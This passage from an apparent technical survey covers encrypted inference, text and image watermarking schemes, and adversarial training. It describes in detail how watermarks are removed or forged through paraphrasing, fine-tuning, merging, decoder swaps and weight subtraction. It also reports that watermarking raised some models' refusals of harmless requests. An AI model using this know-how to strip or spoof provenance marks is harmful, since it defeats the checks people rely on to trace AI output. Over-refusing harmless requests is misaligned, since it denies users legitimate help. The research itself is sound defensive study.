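The technique hides the user's text from the provider, but it doesn't hide the weights from whoever runs the server. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server holds the model in readable form. The paper also assumes that the server follows the procedure correctly, so the encryption doesn't show that the server ran the promised model.

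Speeds have improved but are still far from those of an ordinary chatbot. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted 128-token prompt on one H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight, before generating any reply. Yu and colleagues report just under 100 seconds for each token of the reply, so a 200-token answer would take about five and a half hours. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, depending on the model and the length of the text so far.

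Even these figures don't include choosing the next token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues' system doesn't do this under encryption. If the user's computer has to help at every step, it must stay online throughout, which took 4.72 hours for 16 tokens from the much smaller GPT-2. If the server instead chooses each token without learning what it is, the user's computer doesn't have to stay online, and the server needs only slightly more time.

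Running a model on encrypted data may be more practical for a single input than for a conversation. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports 1.86 hours to classify one encrypted stretch of genetic data, and a hospital might accept that wait for such private data. Genetic data also has to stay secret for decades. CKKS relies on RingLWE, so the quantum algorithm from Anthropic's AI, though still impractical, is a reason for caution, because someone could store the encrypted data now and try to decrypt it later.

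### When privacy hides misuse

A provider that hosts a model can use filters and logs to detect misuse only if it can read what people send. Under homomorphic encryption, the provider cannot tell a doctor's question about a patient from a request for help with a weapon, because both look random.

The provider can still limit the number of requests, and refusals trained into the weights still work because the encrypted calculation approximates the ordinary one. But the provider can't see when a customer repeatedly tries to get around those refusals. It could run a filter under the same encryption to blank out any answer the filter flags. This would slow the service further, and the filter's results would also be encrypted, so the provider wouldn't know which accounts to investigate.

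Few people would wait five hours for a harmful answer when they could run an open-weight model at home. The conflict is more pressing for protected hardware, which is fast enough for everyday use and can hide prompts from the operator. But a filter inside the protected area can read the prompts and send out only a warning that a particular account may have broken the rules. Customers could use attestation to check which filter was running. The provider would then have to decide whether to suspend someone based on a warning, without seeing the conversation that caused it.

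## Experiments on watermarks added during generation

A watermark becomes useful only once a model has produced something, unlike a lock or an encrypted file, which controls who can run the model. Experiments are needed to measure how often a detector will find the mark in a 150-word answer or in a compressed and cropped picture, because the proofs described earlier don't establish these rates. The rates depend heavily on what the model was asked to produce.

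### A tournament for every word

SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "For lunch she made". The software hashes those four words with the secret key and uses the result to give every candidate a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1 for each round:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pasta | 1 | 0 | 1 |
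| salad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| curry | 0 | 1 | 0 |

It then draws eight entrants according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. For example, it might draw "soup" four times, "pasta" twice, and "salad" and "curry" once each. The software pairs them at random, the higher score wins each match, and a coin toss settles ties. In the first round, "pasta" beats "soup", "soup" advances from a match against another "soup", "salad" wins a toss against "pasta", and "curry" wins one against "soup". In the second round, "soup" beats "pasta" and "salad" wins a toss against "curry". "Salad" then beats "soup" in the final, so the software writes "salad".

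The winner's three scores average 1, while a word chosen without the key would average 0.5 in the long run. The gain is usually much smaller than in this example. If the candidates have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the winner's expected score in the first round is

½ + ¼(1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²)

Four equally likely words give 0.69, but a word with a probability of 99 per cent gives only 0.505. Later rounds add less because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice of words.

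Two different words in a two-entrant match are equally likely to have the better score, so averaged over keys, the winner has the same distribution as a single draw from the model. This is not true with three entrants, because a word that fills two of the three places should win two thirds of the time but wins only 7 times in 12. Dathathri and colleagues offer matches with more than two entrants as an option for providers willing to accept some loss of quality for a stronger watermark.

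The experiments generally used 30 rounds. Drawing the entrants for that many rounds would be impractical, since each token would need more than a billion, so efficient versions of the software adjust the probabilities round by round instead. On the open-weight model Gemma 7B, this increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. The software also omits the watermark when the same four preceding tokens have already appeared in the answer, because reusing the same scores can trap a model in a loop.

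### The test on Gemini users

Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then analysed about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which people rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B side by side, using 3,000 questions that called for an explanation. The raters had no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

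The live test could detect very small changes in satisfaction, but only when users noticed a difference and bothered to rate the response. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a fluent answer with a wrong date. The smaller test included a direct question about correctness, but it used a much weaker model than the one Google was serving.

### TextSeal's two keys

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on Aaronson's sampling rule, which leaves a strong mark but always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Their software, developed at Meta, has two keys. For each token, it uses the first key with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Two runs of the same prompt will therefore use different keys at about 18 per cent of positions, so the answers soon diverge.

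The finished text doesn't show which key produced each token, so the detector scores every token under both keys and combines the scores in the proportions in which the keys were used, 0.9 and 0.1. The signal is √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.91 times as strong as with a single key, so the detector needs about 22 per cent more text for the same confidence. Using the keys equally often would give more variety but require twice as much text as a single key.

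TextSeal also gives less weight to predictable tokens, which provide little evidence of a watermark. A small language model estimates how predictable each token was. In one test, an unmarked text had about a 1 in 63,000 chance of scoring as high as the median marked text without the weighting, and about a 1 in 1.6 million chance with it. The drawback is that the detector has to run a language model.

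The third change helps detect watermarks in documents that mix human and generated writing. When a detector scores a whole document, the unmarked words add random variation but no signal. Sander and colleagues put 400 marked tokens into Wikipedia text, and beyond about 4,000 tokens in total, a test of the whole document could no longer detect the watermark even at a 1 per cent false positive rate. TextSeal also searches overlapping windows of different lengths, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of windows. It still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000 when the marked passage made up only 3.3 per cent of a 12,000-token document. It detected three separate fragments in 8,000 tokens, but five fragments of 80 tokens each were too short to detect.

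In Meta's tests, TextSeal left a stronger mark than SynthID-Text at every level of variety in the answers. On long mathematical solutions, the chance of an unmarked text matching the median score was less than 1 in 10²⁷ for TextSeal and about 1 in 10¹² for SynthID-Text. Some of this gap comes from the weighting, which only TextSeal had. Sander and colleagues also gave SynthID-Text 10 rounds instead of 30 and replaced its trained detector with a simpler statistical test. They argue that the trained detector cannot guarantee a false positive rate and works badly on unfamiliar text, and they could not reproduce its published performance. Those are good reasons to avoid the trained detector when the result could be used to accuse someone, but the tests don't show how TextSeal compares with SynthID-Text as Google runs it.

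### Short answers and computer code

The length a detector needs depends on how much choice the model had. For Aaronson's rule, the detector can add up −ln(1 − *r*) over all *T* tokens, where *r* is each token's pseudorandom number. Unmarked text scores *T* on average, with a standard deviation of √*T*. Marked text scores at least

*T* + 0.645 · *T* · *h*

on average, where *h* is the average of −*p* ln *p* and *p* is the model's probability for the token it wrote. If *h* is 0.2, about 580 tokens are enough to find roughly half of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If *h* is 0.1, the same formula gives four times that length.

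Results on real texts can be better than this lower bound. Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal on answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged about 150 tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the true positive rate was 63.3 per cent overall, with 83.3 per cent in Arabic, 79.5 in Chinese, 59.0 in Hindi, 53.6 in English and 51.0 in Japanese. They attribute these differences to how predictable the model's writing is in each language. The detector missed nearly half of the short English answers even though nobody had tried to evade detection.

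Code is even harder to watermark, because one wrong symbol can break a program. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had Llama models rewrite short Python programs while applying Aaronson's rule. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common when raised.

| Model | Temperature | Programs that still worked | True positive rate among working programs, at a 0.1% false positive rate |
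|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.0 | 92% | 3% |
| Llama 8B | 1.4 | 71% | 29% |
| Llama 70B | 1.0 | 92% | 0% |
| Llama 70B | 1.4 | 90% | 0% |

The larger model predicted each token with such high confidence that there was almost nowhere to put a watermark. The programs averaged only 80 or 180 tokens, depending on the test set, and longer programs would offer more places for a mark. A model that rewrites existing code may also have less freedom than one that writes it from scratch. Even so, none of the methods that Fernandez and colleagues tried both kept most programs working and marked them reliably.

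### Patterns in an image's starting noise

Diffusion models offer a different hiding place, the random noise from which a picture begins. To find a pattern there, the detector has to run the generation process backwards, subtracting at each step what the forward step added. It doesn't yet have the earlier, noisier picture *x*ᵢ, so it runs the network on the later one:

*x*ᵢ ≈ *x*ᵢ₊₁ − (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) · *v*(*x*ᵢ₊₁; *t*ᵢ₊₁, ∅)

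The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt, which is used because the detector usually doesn't have the original one. Each step introduces a small error, so the recovered noise is only approximate. Unlike a text detector, this one needs the image model's weights.

Tree-Ring (2023) introduced the approach by writing a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the starting noise. The detector checks whether the recovered noise contains them. The pattern makes the noise not quite random, which somewhat reduces image quality, according to *PGID* (2026). Gaussian Shading (2024) avoids this by encrypting a message and using the encrypted bits to set only the sign of each number in the noise. Encrypted bits look random, so the noise does too. Each bit is repeated in many places so that the detector can tolerate errors. If it recovers each sign correctly only 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote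 over 65 copies still gets the bit right about 95 per cent of the time.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the best recent results in *FARI*, where they replaced the usual 50 backward steps with one. They generated pictures from known noise, distorted them, and trained a small set of extra weights to recover the noise directly. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The software switches these weights off when it generates pictures, so image quality doesn't change. The table gives the true positive rate for Tree-Ring marks in Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

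| Change to the picture | 50 backward steps | FARI |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Random cropping | 100% | 100% |
| Resizing | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Changed brightness | 96.0% | 99.3% |
| Added random noise | 72.6% | 97.9% |

Yang and colleagues trained with ordinary distortions picked at random, not changes designed to fool the detector, although they call their method adversarial training. They had only 1,000 unmarked pictures, so they estimated the 0.1 per cent threshold by fitting a curve. They did not test rotation. For Gaussian Shading, they reported that the average share of message bits the detector read correctly after distortion rose from 97.6 to 98.2 per cent. This share measures how well an identifier survives, not how many pictures a detector would find.

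Neither backward method works if the image software adds fresh randomness at every step, because they can't then retrace the steps to the starting noise. Yang and colleagues also warn that a quick way to recover the noise could make it easier to remove the watermark deliberately.

Researchers have extended Gaussian Shading to video, where it can also locate altered regions. The strongest methods for audio and video usually work on the finished recording, so they can mark recordings from any source. One trained network adds a faint signal and another reads it.

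### Paraphrase and forgery

Paraphrasing damages text watermarks that depend on a window of preceding tokens. SynthID-Text uses a window of four, so the detector can score a token correctly only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If a paraphraser kept 80 per cent of the words, chosen at random, a run of five would survive about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A window of eight would require a run of nine, which would survive about 13 per cent of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). Translation does more damage because it replaces every word, so the detector scores tokens that the watermarking software never selected.

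A short window resists paraphrasing better but makes forgery easier. Someone who collects enough marked answers can learn which words the watermark favours in each context, but each token added to the window multiplies the number of possible contexts. Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, measured this trade-off for a form of the green-list watermark and proposed a scheme called SEEK to ease it.

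| Scheme | Marked news texts found after a ChatGPT paraphrase, at a 1% false positive rate | Forged texts accepted, with the detector set to a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 3 tokens | 83.3% | 98% |
| Window of 4 tokens | 73.5% | 85% |
| Window of 6 tokens | 52.9% | 13% |
| SEEK, window of 6 tokens | 80.5% | 10% |

The forger knew how the scheme worked and had 30,000 watermarked answers, but did not have the key. To remove the watermark, the attacker needed only the text and a paraphrasing model. A model trained specifically to paraphrase weakened detection more than ChatGPT did. With that model at its stronger setting, the detection rate on the same news texts fell to 25.4 per cent for the four-token window and 36.8 per cent for SEEK, again at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

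SEEK adds redundancy to the window. It divides the vocabulary into six groups and gives every word in the window a value from 1 to 6. For example, the colours of the words in group 2 depend only on whether the value 2 appears anywhere in the window. If two words in the window have that value, a paraphraser can replace one of them without changing those colours. Forgers still have to contend with a six-word window.

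Shen and colleagues claim that SEEK improves resistance to forgery by 88.2 per cent, based on a fall in the forgery success rate from 85 per cent with a four-token window to 10 per cent with SEEK. An ordinary six-token window has a rate of 13 per cent, and SEEK's main advantage over it is much better survival under paraphrasing. The tests used forgery methods from earlier research. SEEK has only 64 possible ways to colour the vocabulary, so an attack designed for it might succeed more often.

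### Does a watermark change how a model behaves?

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, argue that tests of writing quality miss a more serious problem with watermarks. They applied a green-list watermark and Aaronson's rule to models with up to 27 billion weights. In their main test, on four models, truthfulness scores fell with both watermarks, and fell further with the green list.

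Watermarking increased Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests by 14.2 per cent with the green list and 43.5 per cent with Aaronson's rule. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2 and 3.9 per cent respectively.

The evidence on the other side includes Google's two tests and a larger human comparison by Sander and colleagues. Their raters compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. They preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no preference in the rest. Refusal rates were 0.7 per cent with the watermark and 0.6 per cent without it. But the questions were ordinary, so these figures are weak evidence of how a watermarked model handles dangerous requests. Thumbs-up ratings could even be misleading here, since a person who wanted a harmful answer may be pleased to get one.

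A green list can change a model's behaviour because it changes token probabilities. It is harder to explain why Aaronson's rule would do so, since it keeps each token's probability the same on average. One possible explanation is that the average is taken over all keys, while a provider uses one key for many answers. Chatbot software often puts the same markers just before every answer. If the watermark hashes those markers, the random numbers for the first word are the same whatever the user asked, and an unlucky key could make thousands of answers more likely to start with "Sorry".

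TextSeal's results on a set of programming problems fit this explanation. With one key, the watermarked model solved 93.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 97.0 per cent for the unmarked model. The difference arose mostly because the watermarked programs left out a line that loads a standard library. Over five keys, the watermarked model averaged 97.6 per cent and the unmarked model 97.1 per cent. The watermarked scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across keys, compared with 0.9 points across runs of the unmarked model. Leaving the watermark out of repeated contexts reduced the deviation across keys to 0.7 points. A provider could therefore run its safety tests with the key it plans to use, and choose another if the results are bad.

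Verma and colleagues instead suggest generating two to four watermarked answers and using a separate scoring model to pick the best. This largely restored truthfulness and safety. For Llama 8B with a modified form of Aaronson's rule, choosing between two answers lowered the true positive rate only from 97.5 to 96.7 per cent, at a false positive rate of 5.9 per cent. But picking the best of several answers would also improve an unwatermarked model, so the method compensates for the damage without removing its cause.

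### What laboratory tests miss

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those in everyday use now. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, and Sander and colleagues say the same of models trained to reason. Detection rates measured on a small model in 2024 may therefore be too optimistic for a leading model in late 2026. Paraphrasers have also improved since the SEEK experiments, which used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

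Laboratory tests also tend to make one change at a time, while people may make several changes to the same image or text. Someone who reposts a picture may crop it, add a caption, take a screenshot and upload it to a site that compresses it again. A student might keep two generated paragraphs, rewrite a third and translate a fourth.

False positive rates as low as a large platform would need are hard to measure. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a site that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. For text, Sander and colleagues checked their thresholds on a million Wikipedia passages, which is better evidence for encyclopedia prose than for contracts or school essays full of stock phrases. Common phrases can make unmarked text score too high or too low under a particular key. Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 keys for each method and kept the one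 that gave the best results on unmarked text.

In experiments, researchers know which watermark to look for, but a teacher or an editor usually doesn't know which model wrote a text, if any did. They would have to try every provider's detector. With 20 independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about 2 per cent of human-written texts would trigger at least one.

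## Experiments on watermarks trained into the weights

The watermarks in those experiments need extra software alongside the network, which anyone running an open-weight model can leave out. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* that deleting a single line of code can be enough to disable the watermark in an open image generator. European drafts on marking AI content asked for watermarks embedded in the weights, which have no such separate step to remove.

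### Image generators that mark their own pictures

In 2021 Ning Yu and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks on pictures that carried a hidden mark, and the networks' own pictures then carried it too. Stable Signature (2023) avoided training a whole model by changing only the decoder, the last part of an image generator, which expands the compressed picture into pixels. It first trained an extractor, a network that reads a hidden message from a picture, and then fine-tuned the decoder until the extractor could read one fixed message in every picture the decoder produced.

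Rebuffi's group at Meta developed this idea further in a method called DistSeal. They first train a second network, an embedder, to hide a 64-bit message *m* in the compressed picture *z*:

*z*′ = *z* + ε*W*(*z*, *m*)

where *W* is the embedder and ε sets the strength of the mark. The extractor learns to read the message even after cropping, compression and similar changes. The developer then picks one message and fine-tunes either the generator, so that it produces marked compressed pictures itself, or the decoder, so that it adds the mark while expanding unmarked ones.

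In a diffusion model, the extractor recovered 94.8 per cent of the bits correctly with the watermark in the generator and 96.8 per cent with it in the decoder, averaged over intact and distorted pictures. FID, where lower is better, rose from 10.66 without a watermark to 10.90 with it in the generator and 11.48 with it in the decoder. In a model that builds pictures from tokens, the extractor recovered 89 to 91 per cent of the bits. Both models generate pictures from a chosen category, such as a breed of dog, rather than from written prompts.

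An unmarked picture would match about half the bits by chance, but 64 bits are enough to separate marked pictures from unmarked ones clearly. With the mark in the diffusion generator, the extractor still read 83 per cent of the bits correctly, or about 53, after pictures were compressed, cropped and darkened in combination. If the bits read from unmarked pictures behaved like coin flips, about one unmarked picture in 20 million would match that well.

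Fine-tuning the generator doesn't affect a mark in the decoder, but a user can remove that mark by swapping in an unmarked decoder if one is public. A mark in the generator survives the swap but fades with fine-tuning. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked diffusion model on 50 unmarked pictures of one category, as a hobbyist might. After 2,500 steps, the extractor read 82 per cent of the bits correctly at a low learning rate and 70 per cent at a higher one. By the same coin-flip reasoning, roughly one unmarked picture in 1,000 would match 70 per cent of the bits, which is too many false matches for a site that checks millions of pictures.

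### Learning from a watermarked teacher

A language model can learn a watermark from another model. In the version that Chenchen Gu and colleagues presented in 2024, the teacher is a model with a green-list watermark added during sampling. The student starts as a copy without that software, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

Σ KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ)

where *q*ₜ is the teacher's set of probabilities for token *t* after the green tokens have had their boost, *p*ₜ is the student's, and KL measures how far apart they are. Afterwards the student favours green tokens by itself.

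Student models learn the watermarking rule imperfectly because a keyed hash assigns unrelated green lists to similar contexts. *OpenMarkX* measures this by how often a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. The figure was 99 per cent for a teacher based on Llama 3 8B and 84 per cent for its student. When the green list depended on the two preceding tokens instead of one, the figure for a student was 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

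OpenMark, the platform's own method, trains the rule together with the student to make the rule easier to learn. A small network reads the ten preceding words and gives every token in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. The teacher multiplies these scores by a constant and adds them to its own. Training then adjusts both the student and the small network to bring the student's and teacher's outputs closer together. Shrinking all the small network's scores to zero would achieve this trivially, so the training objective penalises scores that vanish. The developer keeps the small network secret and uses it to detect the watermark by averaging its scores for the tokens in a text.

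On 200-token texts from Llama 3 8B, OpenMark's true positive rate was 92 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 78 per cent at 0.1 per cent. A student model trained on the fixed green list reached 83 and 54 per cent. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, rose from 3.6 without a watermark to 4.2 with OpenMark and 4.9 with the fixed list. Accuracy on four standard tests of reasoning and mathematics fell by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy fell more, by 8.4 per cent, when the watermarked model worked as an agent that looks things up before answering, and the detector found the watermark in 82 per cent of the final answers.

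### Random noise as the key

GaussMark, which Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari published in 2025, needs no training. The developer picks some of the weights, adds a small random number to each, and keeps the list of random numbers ξ as the secret key. To test a text, the developer computes the gradient *g*, which shows how a small change in each of those weights would alter the probability of that text under the original model. The test score is

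ψ = ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ / (σ‖*g*‖)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Text from the marked model tends to be text that the noise made more likely, so its score tends to be high. If the writer had no access to the key or the marked model, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the text says. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1 per cent on any kind of writing, a guarantee that most of the other weight-embedded methods lack.

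More noise makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with weak noise and strengthens the mark by reinforcement learning. Training rewards the model for writing texts with a high ψ and penalises departures from human writing or from a stronger model's output. The usual penalty, for departing from the original model, would work against the reward, because strengthening the mark necessarily moves the model away from the original.

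MarkTune raised the true positive rate from 79 to 96 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 71 to 98 per cent for Llama 2 7B on 200-token news texts, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Perplexity on news texts and answers to questions was 2 to 4 per cent higher than without a watermark. The developer has to do extra training, but users can run the finished model at its normal speed.

### A marked final layer

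The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers *h*, the network's summary of the text so far, by a grid of weights *U* to give every token a score. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only this layer. They release *U* + Δ*W* in place of *U*, where

Δ*W* = *GSP*

*P* rearranges the summary so that passages with similar meanings are close together. *S* uses the result to choose a blend of 254 green lists, and *G* raises the scores of the tokens on those lists. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so *S* tends to choose similar lists for it. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original.

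In tests on scientific papers and book summaries, OpenStamp detected nearly all 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. True positive rates were lower for Python code, at 92 and 84 per cent. But each test appears to have used about 500 unmarked passages, and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is hard to measure on a sample that size because it amounts to less than one false alarm. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so a threshold set on human writing might not suit another model's output.

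They describe the loss of quality as minimal, and Llama 2 7B was about as accurate as before on three standard tests. But perplexity rose on all four of the other models, by 15 to 21 per cent for three of them and by 48 per cent for the smallest, SmolLM2.

### A few secret experts

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) hide a watermark in three experts chosen with a secret key. They train these experts to favour a fixed green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model to behave normally whenever the router picks other experts.

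The detector runs the suspect text through the marked model to see where the router would have picked a secret expert. At those positions it counts the green tokens, *H*, and computes

*Z* = (*H* − Σμₜ) / √(Σμₜ(1 − μₜ))

where μₜ is the chance that the unmarked model would have written a green token at position *t*. Subtracting this chance means that a common word that happens to be green doesn't count as evidence.

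The scheme was designed to show that a text came from stolen weights, but it would also work for an open release if the developer kept the unmarked version private. Across eight models with 7 to 141 billion weights, it detected an average of 92.5 per cent of watermarked 300-token texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent. Perplexity rose by 14 per cent on average and accuracy fell by 0.4 per cent, but by 1.8 per cent on programming.

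te Lintelo and colleagues took more care than most over false positives. They set the threshold using human writing, text from the unmarked model, text from an unrelated model and text from a fine-tuned relative. A threshold set only on the unmarked model's text would have wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of human writing in the test on one model, OLMoE, instead of the intended 1 per cent.

### Why ordinary changes weaken a mark

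People who download a model often change it for reasons unrelated to watermarks. They fine-tune it for their own subject, merge it with another model to combine the strengths of both, or quantise it, which means rounding the weights so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

In a simple fine-tuning experiment in *OpenMarkX*, a watermarked Llama 3 8B soon lost its watermark when trained on ordinary text but kept it when trained on watermarked text. Ordinary text contains many tokens that the watermark disfavours, and training on each one updates the weights to make such tokens more likely again. OpenMark's training is designed to make the model less sensitive to these updates, but the benefit is modest. After a merge, a marked text had an 87 per cent chance of outscoring an unmarked one with this step and an 82 per cent chance without it.

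Merging weakens the mark. If the original weights are θ and the watermarked weights are θ + Δ, averaging the two models equally gives θ + Δ/2. The mark is then about half as strong, and many texts that used to score just above the threshold fall below it. Quantisation does much less damage because rounding errors don't particularly tend to cancel the mark.

The table shows how all this affected 200-token texts from Llama 3 8B. "Best earlier" is the highest figure among three older methods. All three copy a watermarked teacher, and one also confines the mark to weights that fine-tuning barely changes. FPR is the false positive rate.

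| Change to the weights | OpenMark, 1% FPR | Best earlier, 1% FPR | OpenMark, 5% FPR | Best earlier, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 99% | 96% |
| Rounding to 8 bits (INT8) | 77% | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Rounding to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 79% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| Setting half the weights to zero (SparseGPT) | 89% | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Half-and-half merge with the original | 28% | 14% | 57% | 34% |
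| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 43% | 22% | 70% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 17% | 8% | 37% | 23% |
| Fine-tuning on code, 300 steps | 43% | 41% | 71% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on code, 1,500 steps | 17% | 12% | 39% | 30% |

OpenMark survived fine-tuning and merging better than the older methods, though only barely after 300 steps on code, and it did slightly worse with these two kinds of rounding. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the detector missed more than half of the model's texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning. The figures are much better at 5 per cent, but only because that rate allows five times as many false alarms.

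Souverain suggested in 2025 that watermarks inside a model could withstand quantisation, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and fine-tuning better than other kinds. These results support the suggestion for quantisation and pruning, but not for fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning results from different studies

Other groups report better survival, but under different conditions. All the figures below are for a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

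| Method and model | Fine-tuning | Text tested | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark, Llama 3 8B | All weights, 1,500 steps on mathematics | 200 tokens of web text | 92% | 17% |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 7B | Adapters, one pass through a set of instructions | 200 tokens of news | 99.8% | 100% |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 7B | Same | Answers to instructions | Not reported | 70% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral 7B | Same | Answers to instructions | Not reported | 45% |
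| WoE, mixture-of-experts models | 1,000 steps | 300 tokens | 92.5% (average of eight models) | 60–66% |

These rows don't show which method is the most durable. Adapters are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, and they usually change a model less than training all its weights does. The pass through the instructions took only about 400 steps. WoE's texts were also 50% longer, which gives a detector more evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that MarkTune remained detectable after 1,500 steps, but they also trained adapters, and they used general web text rather than text on a specialised subject.

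OpenStamp's results depended heavily on the test. The fine-tuned Llama model's watermark seemed perfect when the model continued news articles, but the detector identified seven in ten of the same model's answers to instructions. Part of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because most people use chatbots to get answers. On the instruction test, the detection rate was 30 per cent for GaussMark and 9 per cent for a student model trained on a fixed green list.

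### A key that nobody can change

A provider that suspects someone has stolen the key to a sampling watermark can switch to a new key the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can put a new key in the next release, but existing copies keep the old mark. If the old key leaked, the developer could not make that mark trustworthy again. Using a different key for each release would limit the damage. Zhao and colleagues found that a detector with the wrong key flagged marked texts about as rarely as unmarked ones.

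The developer must also keep the unmarked weights private. Anyone who had both the marked and unmarked weights of an OpenStamp model could subtract one from the other and recover the mark, so Bakshi and colleagues say OpenStamp cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. They have released watermarked versions of four popular open models, but these are useful mainly for research, since people can still download the originals.

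For the same reason, a developer can't simply publish an OpenStamp detector, which needs the original weights. People who want to check a text have to send it to the developer, and if the developer closes down or loses interest, checking may become impossible.

Even a perfect watermark in every new model would leave the older ones unmarked. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which researchers used in these experiments, have been available without a watermark for years. They are weak by current standards but good enough to write fake reviews, so someone who wants unmarked text for that purpose can use one of them instead of removing a watermark.

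### Casual users and determined ones

The evidence that these watermarks work is strongest when people use a downloaded model as it is, perhaps in a quantised form. These users have no marking step to switch off, and in most tests the better methods detected about 90 per cent or more of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. However, the tests mostly asked models to continue web pages or news articles, and most of the language models outside the WoE study had 8 billion weights or fewer. Fine-tuning matters too, because adapting open models is one of the main reasons people download them.

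Someone trying to avoid detection can also rewrite the text. After one rewrite by Qwen3.5-9B, OpenMark's detector identified 32 per cent of texts, and after three it identified 17 per cent. MarkTune's detection rate was about 85 per cent after light paraphrasing with a specialised model and about 26 per cent after heavy paraphrasing. OpenStamp's rate was 91 per cent for Llama 2 and 79 per cent for Mistral after a single paraphrase by another model. The false positive rate was 1 per cent in each case, but the paraphrasers differed too much to rank the methods by these figures.

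None of the studies shows that a watermark would survive an attack by someone with time, computing power and a good understanding of the scheme. Each method's designers mostly ran the attacks themselves, and most of their fine-tuning tests stopped within 2,500 steps, by which point detection had often fallen substantially. In a longer test, Bakshi and colleagues replaced OpenStamp's marked final layer with a new one trained for 25,000 steps, but the model then wrote far worse than before. Secrecy also helps the developer because an attacker without the key can't tell whether a change to the weights has removed the mark, as te Lintelo and colleagues explain. A public checking service would remove that advantage.

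A weakened watermark can still be useful when many texts come from one source. If a website published 100 articles written by a fine-tuned model whose watermark the detector finds 17 per cent of the time, about 17 would be flagged, compared with about one if the articles were unmarked. That would be strong evidence that the site had used the model, although one flagged article alone would be weak evidence.

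## Experiments on adversarial training against harmful requests

Adversarial training is supposed to stop a model from producing harmful material, whereas a watermark can help people recognise such material afterwards. In experiments since 2024, adversarial training has made many known attacks much less successful. But models trained this way still fail against attacks unlike those in their training, and they often refuse a larger number of harmless requests.

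### The training objective

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that achieve

min_θ E_*x* [ max_(δ ∈ Δ) *L*(θ, *x* + δ) ]

Here *x* is a harmful request, δ is a change to it, and Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make. The loss *L* is high when the model gives the harmful answer and low when it refuses. The inner part finds the change that raises the current model's loss the most. E averages the result over all requests, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize that average.

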